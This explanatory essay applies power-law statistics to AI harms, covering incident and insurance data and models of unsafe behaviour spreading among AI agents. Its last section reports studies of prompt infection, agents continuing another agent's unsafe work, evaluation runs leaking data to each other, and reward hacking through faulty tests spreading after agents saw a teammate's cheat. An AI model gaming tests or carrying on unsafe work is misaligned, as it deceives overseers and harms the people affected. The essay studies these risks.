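# How power-law losses arise, and whether AI harms share the causes

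## Power-law losses and why their causes matter when data are few

In some kinds of disaster, such as earthquakes and wars, most events do little damage and a few account for most of the total. Statisticians often describe such losses with a power law, a distribution in which the probability of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^(-α) when x is large. A smaller α, called the tail exponent, means a heavier tail. Power laws are heavy-tailed, which means that their tails fall off more slowly than any exponential. In thin-tailed distributions, whose tails fall off at least as fast as an exponential, no single event dominates the total.

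Nobody yet knows what distribution describes losses from AI failures and misuse. This matters to anyone who insures or regulates AI systems, because past losses are a fair guide to future ones only if the distribution has a thin tail. The record of AI incidents is too short to answer the question directly. But researchers in other fields have identified several processes that produce power laws, and we can look for the preconditions of those processes in AI systems without waiting for large losses.

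### Two portfolios with the same average

Two hypothetical portfolios of insured risks each have an average loss of $3 million per event. Losses in the first follow an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed. Losses in the second follow a power law with α = 1.5 and a smallest possible loss of $1 million. The median loss is lower in the second portfolio, at $1.6 million compared with $2.1 million in the first, but very large losses are far more likely. The probability that an event causes a loss above $100 million is about three in a quadrillion in the first portfolio and one in a thousand in the second.

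| Largest loss in the record | Exponential | Power law, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 events, median | $15 million | $28 million |
| 100 events, average | $16 million | $58 million |
| 100 events, level that 1 record in 100 exceeds | $28 million | $463 million |
| 10,000 events, average | $29 million | $1.24 billion |

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review by the physicist Newman, derives the formula for the averages in the right-hand column and shows that the expected largest of n such events grows as n^(1/α). Going from 100 events to 10,000 therefore multiplies the expected largest loss by about 22 in the second portfolio and adds about $14 million to it in the first.

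The top row of the table shows that half of all 100-event records from the power-law portfolio contain no loss above $28 million, which is less than twice the corresponding median for the thin-tailed portfolio. An insurer with such a record could easily mistake the power-law portfolio for the thin-tailed one and charge the same premium for both.

### The tail exponent and its two thresholds

The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite when α is 1 or less.

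As Newman explains, any finite set of losses has a finite average, but when the mean is infinite, the averages of repeated samples differ enormously, so one period's average is no guide to the next. When the tail exponent is between 1 and 2, the average settles, but slowly. The standard deviation tends to keep growing as the record gets longer, mostly in jumps when a new largest event arrives, so a safety margin of "three standard deviations" has no stable size.

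The growth of the largest loss illustrates the thresholds. With ten times as many events, the typical largest loss becomes about 2.2 times as big at α = 3, 4.6 times at α = 1.5 and 18 times at α = 0.8. At α = 0.8 the largest loss grows faster than the number of events, and one event can make up a sizeable share of the total however long the record is.

Estimates from real data fall on both sides of these thresholds. Newman, like most physicists, reports the exponent of the probability density, which is one greater than the tail exponent. Subtracting one from his estimates gives tail exponents of 0.80 for the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, 1.09 for the fortunes of the richest Americans, 1.30 for the populations of US cities and 2.04 for citations to scientific papers. He cautions that his error bars cover only sampling error, not the possibility that a power law is the wrong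 model for some of the data.

### Adding, multiplying and triggering

Thin tails often arise when each observation is the sum of many small, independent effects. This is the standard justification for the bell-shaped normal distribution, according to the encyclopedia article *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (Sornette, 2007). The total lands far from the average only if a great many of the effects push the same way, and the chance of that shrinks very fast as the distance grows.

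Suppose a hundred coin tosses determine the size of a loss, and each head adds $2 million. The average loss is $100 million and the standard deviation is $10 million. The probability of a loss of $150 million or more is less than one in a million.

Suppose the same tosses multiply the loss instead. It starts at $1 million, and each head doubles it while each tail halves it. The median is still $1 million, but one standard deviation of bad luck multiplies the loss by 2^10, or 1,024. The logarithm of the loss is a sum of independent steps, so it is approximately normal and the loss itself is approximately lognormal. Newman notes that a slight modification gives this process a true power law, either a floor below which the loss cannot fall or a random amount added at each step in addition to the multiplication.

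Failures can also trigger one another. They are then not independent, and the size of an event depends on how long the chain of failures gets. Even an accurate count of small faults therefore does not determine how likely very large losses are. Ten thousand independent errors in a year may produce a more predictable total loss than a much smaller number that multiply or trigger one another.

### Lognormals and cutoffs

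A lognormal and a power law are easy to tell apart in theory. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the tail of a power law is a straight line with slope -α, whereas a lognormal bends steadily downwards. A lognormal also has a finite mean and variance whatever its parameters.

The bend can be hard to see. On log-log axes, a lognormal density is a quadratic curve, and Newman points out that any quadratic curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. In his example, a product of 100 random factors that each typically vary up or down by a factor of about 2.7, the data would have to span more than four orders of magnitude before the curvature showed. Sornette adds another distribution that can be mistaken for a power law, the stretched exponential, a family of curves between the exponential and the power law. With suitable parameters, it matches a power law as closely as one likes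 over any finite range.

The choice of distribution matters beyond the range of the data. In the second portfolio, one loss in ten exceeds $4.6 million and one in a hundred exceeds $21.5 million. A lognormal can match both figures exactly, but the power law makes a loss above $100 million a little under three times as likely as the lognormal does, and a loss above $1 billion about 80 times as likely. An analyst with a hundred past losses has almost no observations in the range where the two distributions diverge.

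No real loss grows without limit. A war cannot kill more people than live in the countries at war. Every power law for a finite system therefore has a cutoff, a size above which the law stops holding, either because the event has reached the whole system or because something stops it first.

A cutoff makes the mean finite for any α, but if the tail is heavy enough, the mean depends strongly on where the cutoff lies, so the exponent alone is not enough to price the risk. For example, if α is 0.8 and the smallest loss is $1 million, the average loss is about $16 million when losses are capped at $1 billion and about $75 million when they are capped at $1 trillion.

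Few events come near a cutoff, so it is seldom visible in the data. Sornette recounts how researchers saw a break at magnitude 6.4 in the Californian earthquake record and attributed it to the finite thickness of the Earth's crust, but the break turned out to be a chance fluctuation. The power law for earthquake energies seems to hold up to magnitude 7.5 in California and to about 8 or 8.5 worldwide. Sornette also argues that the opposite error occurs, and calls extreme events that exceed even the power law's predictions "kings".

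### What twenty events can show

The usual way to find a power law was to plot a histogram of the data on logarithmic scales and fit a straight line to it. Goldstein, Morris and Yen (2004), in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, warned that this can give very inaccurate results. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested the method on 10,000 artificial values drawn from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. A least-squares line through the histogram gave an exponent of 0.39 when the bins had equal width and 0.19 when they widened towards the tail. Either estimate would imply an infinite mean, but the true mean was three times the smallest value.

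Their preferred method is maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent under which the observed losses are most probable. For k losses x_1, ..., x_k above a threshold x_min, the estimate is

α = k / [ln(x_1/x_min) + ... + ln(x_k/x_min)],

and its standard error is about α/√k. On the same artificial data it gave 1.50.

A short record leaves the estimate very uncertain. If 20 losses are large enough to belong to the tail and the estimate is 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/√20, or about 0.34, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.84 to 2.16. The mean is infinite at the bottom of that interval, while both the mean and the variance are finite at the top. If the tail starts at $1 million, one tail event in 10,000 exceeds about $71 million at the top of the interval, but about $58 billion at the bottom.

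The number of further events needed depends on the exponent. If the estimate stays at 1.5, about 35 tail events are enough for the interval to exclude both thresholds. If it is 1.1, about 465 are needed to exclude an infinite mean. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the losses are independent, that the record includes all the large ones and that the analyst knows where the tail begins. They also assume that the losses follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues stress that maximum likelihood cannot show that this last assumption is false, because it finds the best-fitting power law for any data.

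They therefore make the estimate part of a three-step procedure. The analyst first estimates both the threshold and the exponent. The analyst then tests the fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the fitted one. This gap is used to compute a p-value, here the probability that data from a true power law would fit at least as badly as the real data do.

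A small p-value here counts against the power law, whereas in medicine or psychology it usually supports the effect the researcher hopes to find. Clauset and colleagues treat the power law as plausible if p is above 0.1 and reject it otherwise.

Passing the test does not rule out other distributions, so the last step is to compare the power law with alternatives, such as the lognormal, using a likelihood ratio. The analyst calculates the probability of the data under each distribution and takes the logarithm of the ratio. If the result differs significantly from zero, its sign shows which distribution fits better. Otherwise, the analyst cannot tell from the data which one fits better.

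With only 20 losses, a power law and a lognormal will often both survive the test, because so few points scatter widely around any curve. A high p-value from a short record is therefore weak evidence for a power law. Sornette mentions a rule of thumb that a power law is meaningful only if it holds over two to three powers of ten on both axes. Covering two powers of ten on the probability axis alone requires at least a hundred events in the tail. With a longer record, the test may still reject the power law. Clauset and colleagues applied their procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had conjectured to follow power laws, and ruled out the power law for some of them.

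### Reasoning from the process to the tail

When there are too few losses to fit a curve, one can instead identify the process that produces them, check whether its preconditions hold, and infer the family of distributions from that. An engineer who knows that a system's faults are independent, limited in size and merely add up can expect a thin tail before any disaster has happened. If each fault puts extra load on the parts that still work, the engineer has reason to worry about a heavy tail. This method usually gives a family of distributions and perhaps a rough range for α. An exact exponent would need more detail about the system than anyone is likely to have.

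Checking the preconditions is essential, as one of Newman's examples shows. In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule modelled the number of species in a genus by assuming that every existing species is equally likely to split in two. For flowering plants his model predicts a tail exponent of about 1.5, and the measured value was 1.5 ± 0.1. Newman thinks this agreement is probably a coincidence, because species and genera die out and the model has no extinctions. Sornette similarly argues that, because several mechanisms can produce the same power law, reproducing it is only a first test of a model, and researchers should also check the model's other predictions.

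Five processes could give AI harms a power-law distribution. In multiplicative growth, each step multiplies the size of the harm by a random factor. Newman's and Sornette's reviews both describe this process and the constraint that turns a lognormal into a power law. In a network cascade, the failure of one part causes failures in the parts that depend on it. The most similar models in the reviews are those of percolation, in which connected clusters of every size form at a critical density, and Sornette also lists "contact processes". In preferential attachment, which both reviews trace back to Yule, newcomers join whatever is already large, as when a much-cited paper attracts further citations. In self-organized criticality, an idea of the physicist Per Bak and his colleagues, a system drives itself to a point where a small disturbance can set off an event of any size. The fifth process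 is a contest with strategic adversaries, who choose their targets and adapt to the defences. Newman reports a power law for wars, but neither he nor Sornette lists such contests among the mechanisms, and the case for them rests on research into terrorism and armed conflict.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, compares thin and long tails in his 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, using a table he calls a caricature. Under thin tails, the whole group determines the total, and no single event can grow far beyond the average. When tails are long, a few extreme cases determine the total, and one event can escalate until it outweighs many others combined. His examples of possible tail events include someone using an AI system to develop a bioweapon and an AI system breaking into a bank and wiping its financial records. He argues that one such event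 could define the overall impact of an AI system's deployment.

Hendrycks also shows that a small change in the probability of a large loss can reverse a comparison of costs and benefits. A gamble that wins $15 with a probability of 99.9% and loses $10,000 otherwise has an expected gain of about $5. If the probability of winning falls to 99.7%, the gamble has an expected loss of about $15. A decision to deploy an AI system could depend on an equally small difference in a probability that nobody can estimate well.

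Other AI safety writing has reasoned more directly from a process to the heavy tail it produces, though about benefits. It uses multiplicative factors and preferential attachment to explain why a few researchers have most of the influence. For hazards, Hendrycks recommends looking at the frequency distribution, which shows how often events of each size occur. Seismologists have such a distribution for earthquakes, but for AI harms it would have to come from incident databases and insurance claims.

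## What the record of AI incidents and claims shows

The AI Incident Database, one of the most prominent public records of AI harms, is a crowd-sourced collection of news coverage. Its compilers merge all reports of the same event into one entry. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that part of the rise reflects growing press attention to AI. Atherton added that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of their coverage reaches the database.

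Missing incidents can distort an estimate of the tail exponent only if losses of some sizes are more likely to go missing than others. Journalists presumably notice large losses more often. Suppose the chance of a loss entering the record grows with the square root of its size, so that a $100 million loss is ten times as likely to appear as a $1 million loss. A true tail exponent of 1.5 would then be estimated as 1.0, which is low enough to imply an infinite mean. Companies that keep their worst losses quiet would bias the estimate upward.

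The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the database. A language model reads the reports of each incident and classifies its cause, type of harm and severity. According to MIT, the model's classifications match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' classifications match each other, although some are probably wrong. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the June 2026 version, which covers 1,498 incidents and rates each from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The paper mentions fields for numbers of people but none for amounts of money.

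Ratings that are accurate overall can still mislead about the tail. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and 10 have a rating of 5. If a model wrongly gave the top rating to one incident in 150, those errors alone would produce ten such ratings.

### Lawsuits and insurance claims

Lawsuits and insurance claims should be better sources of money amounts. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) studied the insurance of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to act with little or no human direction at each step. In a George Washington University litigation database, they counted 173 lawsuits over generative or frontier AI filed between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a press report of about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025 alone, so the total depends heavily on which suits are counted.

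A newly filed suit contains only allegations, and the sum a plaintiff demands may differ greatly from the actual loss. Many cases settle out of court, and others take months or years to resolve. If larger claims take longer, a dataset of closed cases will make the tail look thinner than it is.

Insurers don't necessarily know how much they have paid for losses involving AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from policies that neither expressly cover nor exclude AI. An insurer can settle a claim under an ordinary cyber or professional liability policy without recording that an AI system was involved. Insurers have also tended to keep loss data private in new lines of business. Some now exclude AI from their policies altogether, which will keep those losses out of future claims records.

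### Near misses and the definition of one event

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. Loss data omit the near misses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, also require actual harm in most cases before a company must report. In one of the paper's ten test cases, a platform for AI agents had left its database exposed. The harm was a 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, so a table of losses would show a minor event or nothing, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw.

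Another difficulty is that high reporting thresholds can leave few losses to study. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A threshold alone does not prevent estimating the tail exponent, because the estimate uses only losses above some minimum. But if losses follow a power law with α = 1.5 from $1 million upwards, only about one in 32,000 exceeds $1 billion.

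An analyst must also decide what counts as one event. At one point, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, and the whole episode 4 or 5. Treating the episode as one event adds an extreme value to the record, while counting each image separately adds a huge number of small values and makes the tail look much thinner. EU rules address this by requiring financial firms to combine computer incidents with the same root cause.

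### Incidents per unit of use

Deaths per mile driven is one measure of road safety. Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar index for AI from public data. The index comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the lead author and has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

Its incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures. The companies' disclosures include content removals and account bans. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models, which is given double weight.

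From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. The table shows this result alongside narrower comparisons from the same study.

| Incidents compared with usage | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Final ratio (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both full indices, 2023–2025 | 3.8-fold | 19-fold | 20% |
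| Database entries and business spending, 2023–2025 | about 2-fold | 25-fold | 9% |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | about 3-fold | 25-fold | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | 88% |

The last row is the only one that compares a single company's incidents with its own usage, and it shows only a small fall, though over one year instead of two. Trout and colleagues think that OpenAI may have become better at finding violations. They also recalculated the ratio with one or two series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 combinations. One odd series is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but leaving series out cannot remove a bias that most of them share, such as underreporting.

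They list further weaknesses. Three annual figures are too few to establish a trend. The incident index mixes actual harms, harms that companies prevented and unproven allegations. Most of the usage data come from consumers, but the study is mainly about businesses, which have reasons to hide their failures. They also note that the distribution of losses can't be inferred from the ratio.

### Larger single losses

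Trout and colleagues argue that the worst losses from single incidents appear to be rising even as the rate of incidents falls. Their earliest example is from 2022, when an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour. By 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was suing Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that recent wrongful death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

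These examples are a court-ordered refund, an allegation and a forecast, so they are weak evidence of a trend in actual losses. Wei and Heim also mention a $25.6 million scam, reported in 2024, in which criminals used AI.

Even a real rise in the largest loss could come from a greater number of losses rather than a heavier tail. If the number of losses grew 3.8-fold, as the incident index did, and their sizes kept following the same power law with α = 1.5, the expected largest loss would grow about 2.4-fold. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst would need data on ordinary losses as well as the famous ones.

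Trout and colleagues conclude that the loss distribution for AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. They cite the growing abilities of AI models, such as finding unknown software vulnerabilities, and businesses' dependence on a few model providers. These are reasons to expect large losses in future, not measurements of past losses. They also write that, if the tail were heavy enough, each new policy could expose an insurer to more catastrophic loss than its premium would cover.

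### Why severity grades cannot give a tail exponent

A Gini index measures how unevenly a total is spread. It is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one share makes up nearly everything. If monetary losses follow a power law from the smallest loss upwards, with a tail exponent α above 1, the index is 1/(2α - 1). An index of 0.5 would therefore imply a tail exponent of 1.5.

Giudici and colleagues calculated Gini indices for AI harms from counts of incidents instead of amounts of money. For each of the ten kinds of harm, they counted the incidents at each of the five positive severity grades in MIT's data, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. An index is high when most incidents have the same grade, whichever grade that is.

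Environmental harm has the highest score on the main distance-based index, 0.461. This is close to the 0.462 that the formula gives when every incident has the same grade, because nearly all of the ratings for environmental harm are low. It would score just as high if nearly all of them were catastrophic. Malicious content has the lowest score, 0.359, although its direct ratings lean furthest towards the severe end.

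Giudici and colleagues' other main index, which is based on volumes, ranks the ten harms in exactly the reverse order of direct severity. They caution that a high score does not by itself mean greater severity, but still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention when setting priorities. Their severity ratings give little support for that suggestion.

A better index would not solve the problem, because grades rank losses without showing how far apart they are. If the number of incidents at or above a grade falls to a tenth with each step up the scale, the tail exponent still depends on how much the minimum loss for a grade rises with each step. The exponent is 1 if the minimum rises tenfold, 0.5 if it rises a hundredfold, and 2 if it rises by a factor of about 3.2.

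Fixed dollar boundaries would allow a rough estimate. But the top grade would still have no upper limit, so a loss just above its boundary would get the same grade as one a thousand times larger.

### Expert estimates of catastrophic harm

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

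Assuming organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the average remained above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. People who agree to answer a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the most accurate forecasters did. The 24 probabilities also cannot be added, because the risks overlap and the catastrophes they could cause are probably correlated.

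Even well-calibrated answers would reveal little about the distribution of individual losses. After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. An annual total that large can come from many moderate frauds, without a heavy tail in the size of individual losses.

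### What a usable dataset would contain

The incident-to-usage index, the Gini indices and the Delphi probabilities are not tail fits, and none of them provides the list of individual losses, in money or lives, that a fit requires. Trout and colleagues propose a shared industry database in which each entry would include estimated losses, the type of harm, the AI system and its version, the people and organisations affected, any known root cause and the dates.

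To estimate a tail, analysts most need a database that includes every loss above a stated amount, or at least a known share of them. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems. A comparable figure for AI would let analysts correct for missing losses if it were broken down by size of loss.

The database would have to include settlements and their amounts, without names if necessary, and label unresolved claims so that nobody counts them as zero. Recording root causes would let analysts combine losses from the same fault. Near misses should also be included, separately from losses, with a note of what stopped them. Usage figures would show whether losses were rising faster than exposure. Some losses would still go unrecorded, because AI agents often fail without any visible error and keep producing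 plausible but wrong results.

The number of losses needed could range from a few dozen to several hundred, depending on the exponent. But Trout and colleagues expect data on AI losses to go out of date within months, since the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. A record collected over ten years would mix losses from very different systems.

Insurers would gather data faster if they pooled their claims. US malpractice insurers and anaesthesiologists began to do this after premiums rose in the 1970s, and used the data to develop safer practices. Major cyber insurers formed a similar partnership, CyberAcuView, only in 2021.

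## Multiplicative growth: unsafe behaviour spreading among AI agents

Harm grows multiplicatively when it increases in proportion to its current size. A computer worm spreads this way at first, because each infected machine infects others at about the same rate and most machines are still uninfected. AI agents could similarly pass unsafe behaviour to one another through messages and shared files. Whether the sizes of such events follow a power law depends mainly on how the growth ends.

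### Growth that ends at a random time

Suppose a harm starts at size s0 and grows exponentially at rate g, so its size after t hours is s0·e^(gt). Suppose also that something ends it at a constant rate μ per hour, so its chance of ending in the next hour doesn't depend on its age or size. The probability that it is still growing after t hours is then e^(-μt).

The harm exceeds a size s only if it lasts longer than ln(s/s0)/g hours. Putting that time into the survival probability gives

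P(size > s) = e^(-μ·ln(s/s0)/g) = (s/s0)^(-μ/g).

This is a power law with a tail exponent of α = μ/g. Newman credits the argument to Reed and Hughes, who suggested that variations on it may explain the sizes of cities, incomes and biological groups. Sornette lists a similar mechanism, exponential growth observed at random times, which gives a tail exponent of 1.

For example, a harm that doubles every 4 hours has a growth rate of g = ln(2)/4, or about 0.173 per hour. The table shows how its final size depends on the average time to containment.

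| Average time to containment | α | Median final size | Chance of growing 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.48 | 4.2 times the start | 1 in 28 |
| 6 hours | 0.96 | 2.1 times the start | 1 in 790 |
| 3 hours | 1.92 | 1.4 times the start | 1 in 620,000 |

Cutting the average containment time from 12 hours to 3 reduces the size of the median event by about two thirds, but it makes thousandfold growth about 22,000 times less likely. The mean size is finite only if containment takes less than 1.44 doubling times on average, which is 5.8 hours here. The variance is finite only if the average is below half that, or 2.9 hours.

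Only the ratio of the two rates affects α. If agents start working twice as fast and the people who monitor them do not, g doubles and α halves. Preventing half of the outbreaks would halve the number of very large losses, but α would not change, so the tail would be as heavy as before.

The derivation assumes that the whole event ends at once, as when an operator shuts down a system that all the agents share. Agents that drop out one by one reduce the growth rate g instead. Independent dropouts are very unlikely to end a growing outbreak that already has hundreds of participants.

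### When detection depends on size

Large outbreaks leave more traces than small ones, so μ may rise as the harm grows. If both rates depend on the current size u, the same reasoning gives

P(size > s) = exp(-∫ μ(u)/(g(u)·u) du), with the integral running from s0 to s.

On a log-log plot, the slope of this curve at size s is -μ(s)/g(s), so the curve follows a power law only if the ratio of the two rates stays roughly constant as the event grows.

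If the chance of being stopped is proportional to size, so that μ(u) = k·u, the integrand is the constant k/g and the probability is e^(-k(s - s0)/g). This is an exponential distribution, so the tail is thin however fast the harm grows.

A mixture of the two cases is more realistic. Suppose an outbreak starts with one agent, doubles every 4 hours and has a baseline containment time averaging 12 hours. Each affected agent also adds 0.001 per hour to the stopping rate. Without that increase, 3.6% of outbreaks would exceed 1,000 agents and 1.2% would exceed 10,000. With it, about one in 9,000 exceeds 1,000 agents, and the chance of exceeding 10,000 is negligible. The power law holds for small outbreaks but cuts off at a few hundred agents.

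Detection thins the tail less when it depends less strongly on size. For example, if the stopping rate rises with the square root of size, sizes follow a stretched exponential distribution.

An outbreak can keep growing after it is detected. Suppose a monitor always raises an alarm when an outbreak reaches 100 agents, but the response takes a random time with an exponential distribution and an average of 12 hours. If the outbreak keeps doubling every 4 hours, growth during the delay multiplies its size by a random factor that follows a power law with α = 0.48. The tail is then as heavy as it was without the alarm. A firm upper limit on response time would prevent this by capping growth after the alarm.

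### When the population is limited

An outbreak among N agents cannot affect more than N of them. In the simplest case, it grows exponentially until it reaches all of them, then stops. Every outbreak that would have grown larger ends at exactly N, so the distribution has a spike there. With 1,000 agents, 3.6% of outbreaks reach all of them if α = 0.48, but only about one in 590,000 does if α = 1.92.

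Growth would usually slow before that point, because affected agents increasingly meet others already affected. Logistic growth describes this by making the growth rate proportional to the share of agents still unaffected. The spike then becomes a broader concentration of outbreaks near the maximum, which appears only if α is below 1. In the example with 1,000 agents and α = 0.48, about 0.6% of outbreaks end with 800 to 900 agents affected and about 1.25% with more than 900.

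In such a system, moderately large outbreaks are a poor guide to how big larger ones will be. Small outbreaks would follow a power law, while the largest would form a separate group that reached nearly every agent. The size of the largest possible outbreak depends on how many agents can reach one another, which an engineer can sometimes find out in advance.

### Random growth with a floor or an inflow

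Growth rates also vary from hour to hour. In economics, Gibrat's law is the assumption that each period multiplies size by a random factor whose distribution does not depend on the current size. Under this assumption, sizes after a fixed time are approximately lognormal, as with the coin tosses that double or halve a loss.

The fixed time is essential to this result. If a company runs every group of agents for exactly 24 hours, the final sizes should be roughly lognormal. If the groups end at random, at a constant rate, the tail is a power law again. Its exponent is the positive solution of

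mα + σ²α²/2 = μ,

where m is the average growth of the logarithm per hour and σ² is its variance per hour. With no variation, this reduces to α = μ/m, the earlier result.

Random variation in growth makes the tail heavier. Suppose the median size of an outbreak still doubles every 4 hours, but an outbreak one standard deviation above or below the median after 4 hours is twice or half the median size. The tail exponent α then falls from 1.92 to 1.32 if containment takes 3 hours on average, but only from 0.48 to 0.42 if it takes 12 hours.

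A power law can also arise in a process that never ends, as long as sizes usually shrink but something keeps them from shrinking to nothing. In the economist David Champernowne's model of incomes, a floor does this. For example, a quantity might double with probability 1/3 and halve with probability 2/3 at each step, but never fall below $1 million. In the long run, moves up from $1 million to $2 million must be as frequent as moves down from $2 million to $1 million. Since a move down is twice as likely as a move up, $2 million must be half as common as $1 million, $4 million half as common as $2 million, and so on. The tail exponent is therefore 1. If the probability of doubling is 1/5, the same argument gives an exponent of 2.

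The other standard version, the Kesten process, has no floor but adds a new amount at each step. A size s becomes A·s + B, where A is the random growth factor and B is the amount added. The tail exponent α solves E[A^α] = 1, where E denotes the average. With the doubling and halving probabilities above, the exponents are again 1 and 2.

For AI agents, the inflow would be agents that start to behave unsafely without influence from other agents, and the growth factor would combine the spread of unsafe behaviour with agents' recovery from it. Even if the behaviour usually dies out, the number of unsafe agents could have a very heavy tail if the behaviour occasionally spreads for several steps in a row. This model suits a large population of agents that runs for months, while growth with random stopping better suits a single incident with a beginning and an end.

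### Experiments on spreading behaviour

The earliest demonstrations were simulations of deliberate attacks. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers from 2024. In *Agent Smith*, an adversarial image in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as agents interacted in pairs. *Prompt Infection* studied text that copies itself from one agent to another.

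Even under ideal conditions for an attacker, this kind of spread is logistic. If each affected agent meets one other agent per round, the number affected can at most double each round, so reaching a million agents takes at least 20 rounds. The spread takes longer in practice because later meetings are often between two agents that are already affected.

Both papers involved content that someone had designed to spread. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent asked whether agents would also continue ordinary unsafe work that another agent had begun. They built 20 scenarios, such as handling a refund or releasing software, and tested each model under three conditions. The agent received a legitimate task in the first condition and an openly malicious request in the second. In the third, it received the history of another agent's work on the same malicious request and was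 told only to continue. The history ended with a harmful action that the other agent had proposed but not carried out.

| Model | Harm in normal tasks | Harm after malicious request | Harm after another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Three of the four models were much more likely to cause harm when they inherited unsafe work than when they received the same objective as a direct request. The 5-point difference for the fourth model, Qwen, is based on only three scenarios and could easily be due to chance.

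In the growth model, the values in the first column affect how often outbreaks start, and those in the last affect how fast they grow. If every affected agent exposes others at the same rate and none recovers, g is the exposure rate multiplied by the share of exposed agents that adopt the behaviour. For the number of affected agents to double every 4 hours, each would have to expose a new agent about every 5.5 hours at 95% adoption, or every 2.3 hours at 40%. If the exposure and stopping rates were the same in both cases, α would be about 2.4 times as high at 40% adoption as at 95%.

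A low chance that any one agent starts behaving unsafely gives limited protection in a large population. If each decision independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading an agent into unsafe behaviour, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 50,000 decisions will do so.

Wu and colleagues generated the unsafe histories with a modified model whose refusals they had weakened, and inserted them directly into the next agent's context. They therefore did not show unsafe behaviour spreading among agents on its own, and nobody knows whether agents would produce similar histories in normal use or pass them on. They also ran each model only once per scenario and condition, so even a result of no harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 14%.

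The experiment does not give a recovery rate either. When Wu and colleagues cut the histories short, DeepSeek's model caused no harm in 60 runs, but it did not complete any task safely. It timed out in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. An agent that stalls might still expose others to the unsafe material.

Unsafe behaviour also needs a channel between agents to spread. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups for evaluating agents and found that separate runs are not always isolated. One setup, in its default configuration, let two supposedly separate runs exchange data, while another blocked a similar attempt. The number of agents an outbreak can reach may therefore depend on settings that operators have never checked.

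Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, comes closer to observing spread directly. The study included 17 preregistered experiments in which six frontier models did programming tasks and could cheat by exploiting a faulty automated test. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. The figure was 4% among agents that saw only legitimate work, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026).

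Even after an AI reviewer had rejected almost all of the cheats, 34% of the agents still cheated. A rejected cheat can evidently still spread if it stays in a shared record, so detecting a cheat should count towards μ only if the cheat is also removed or made inaccessible.

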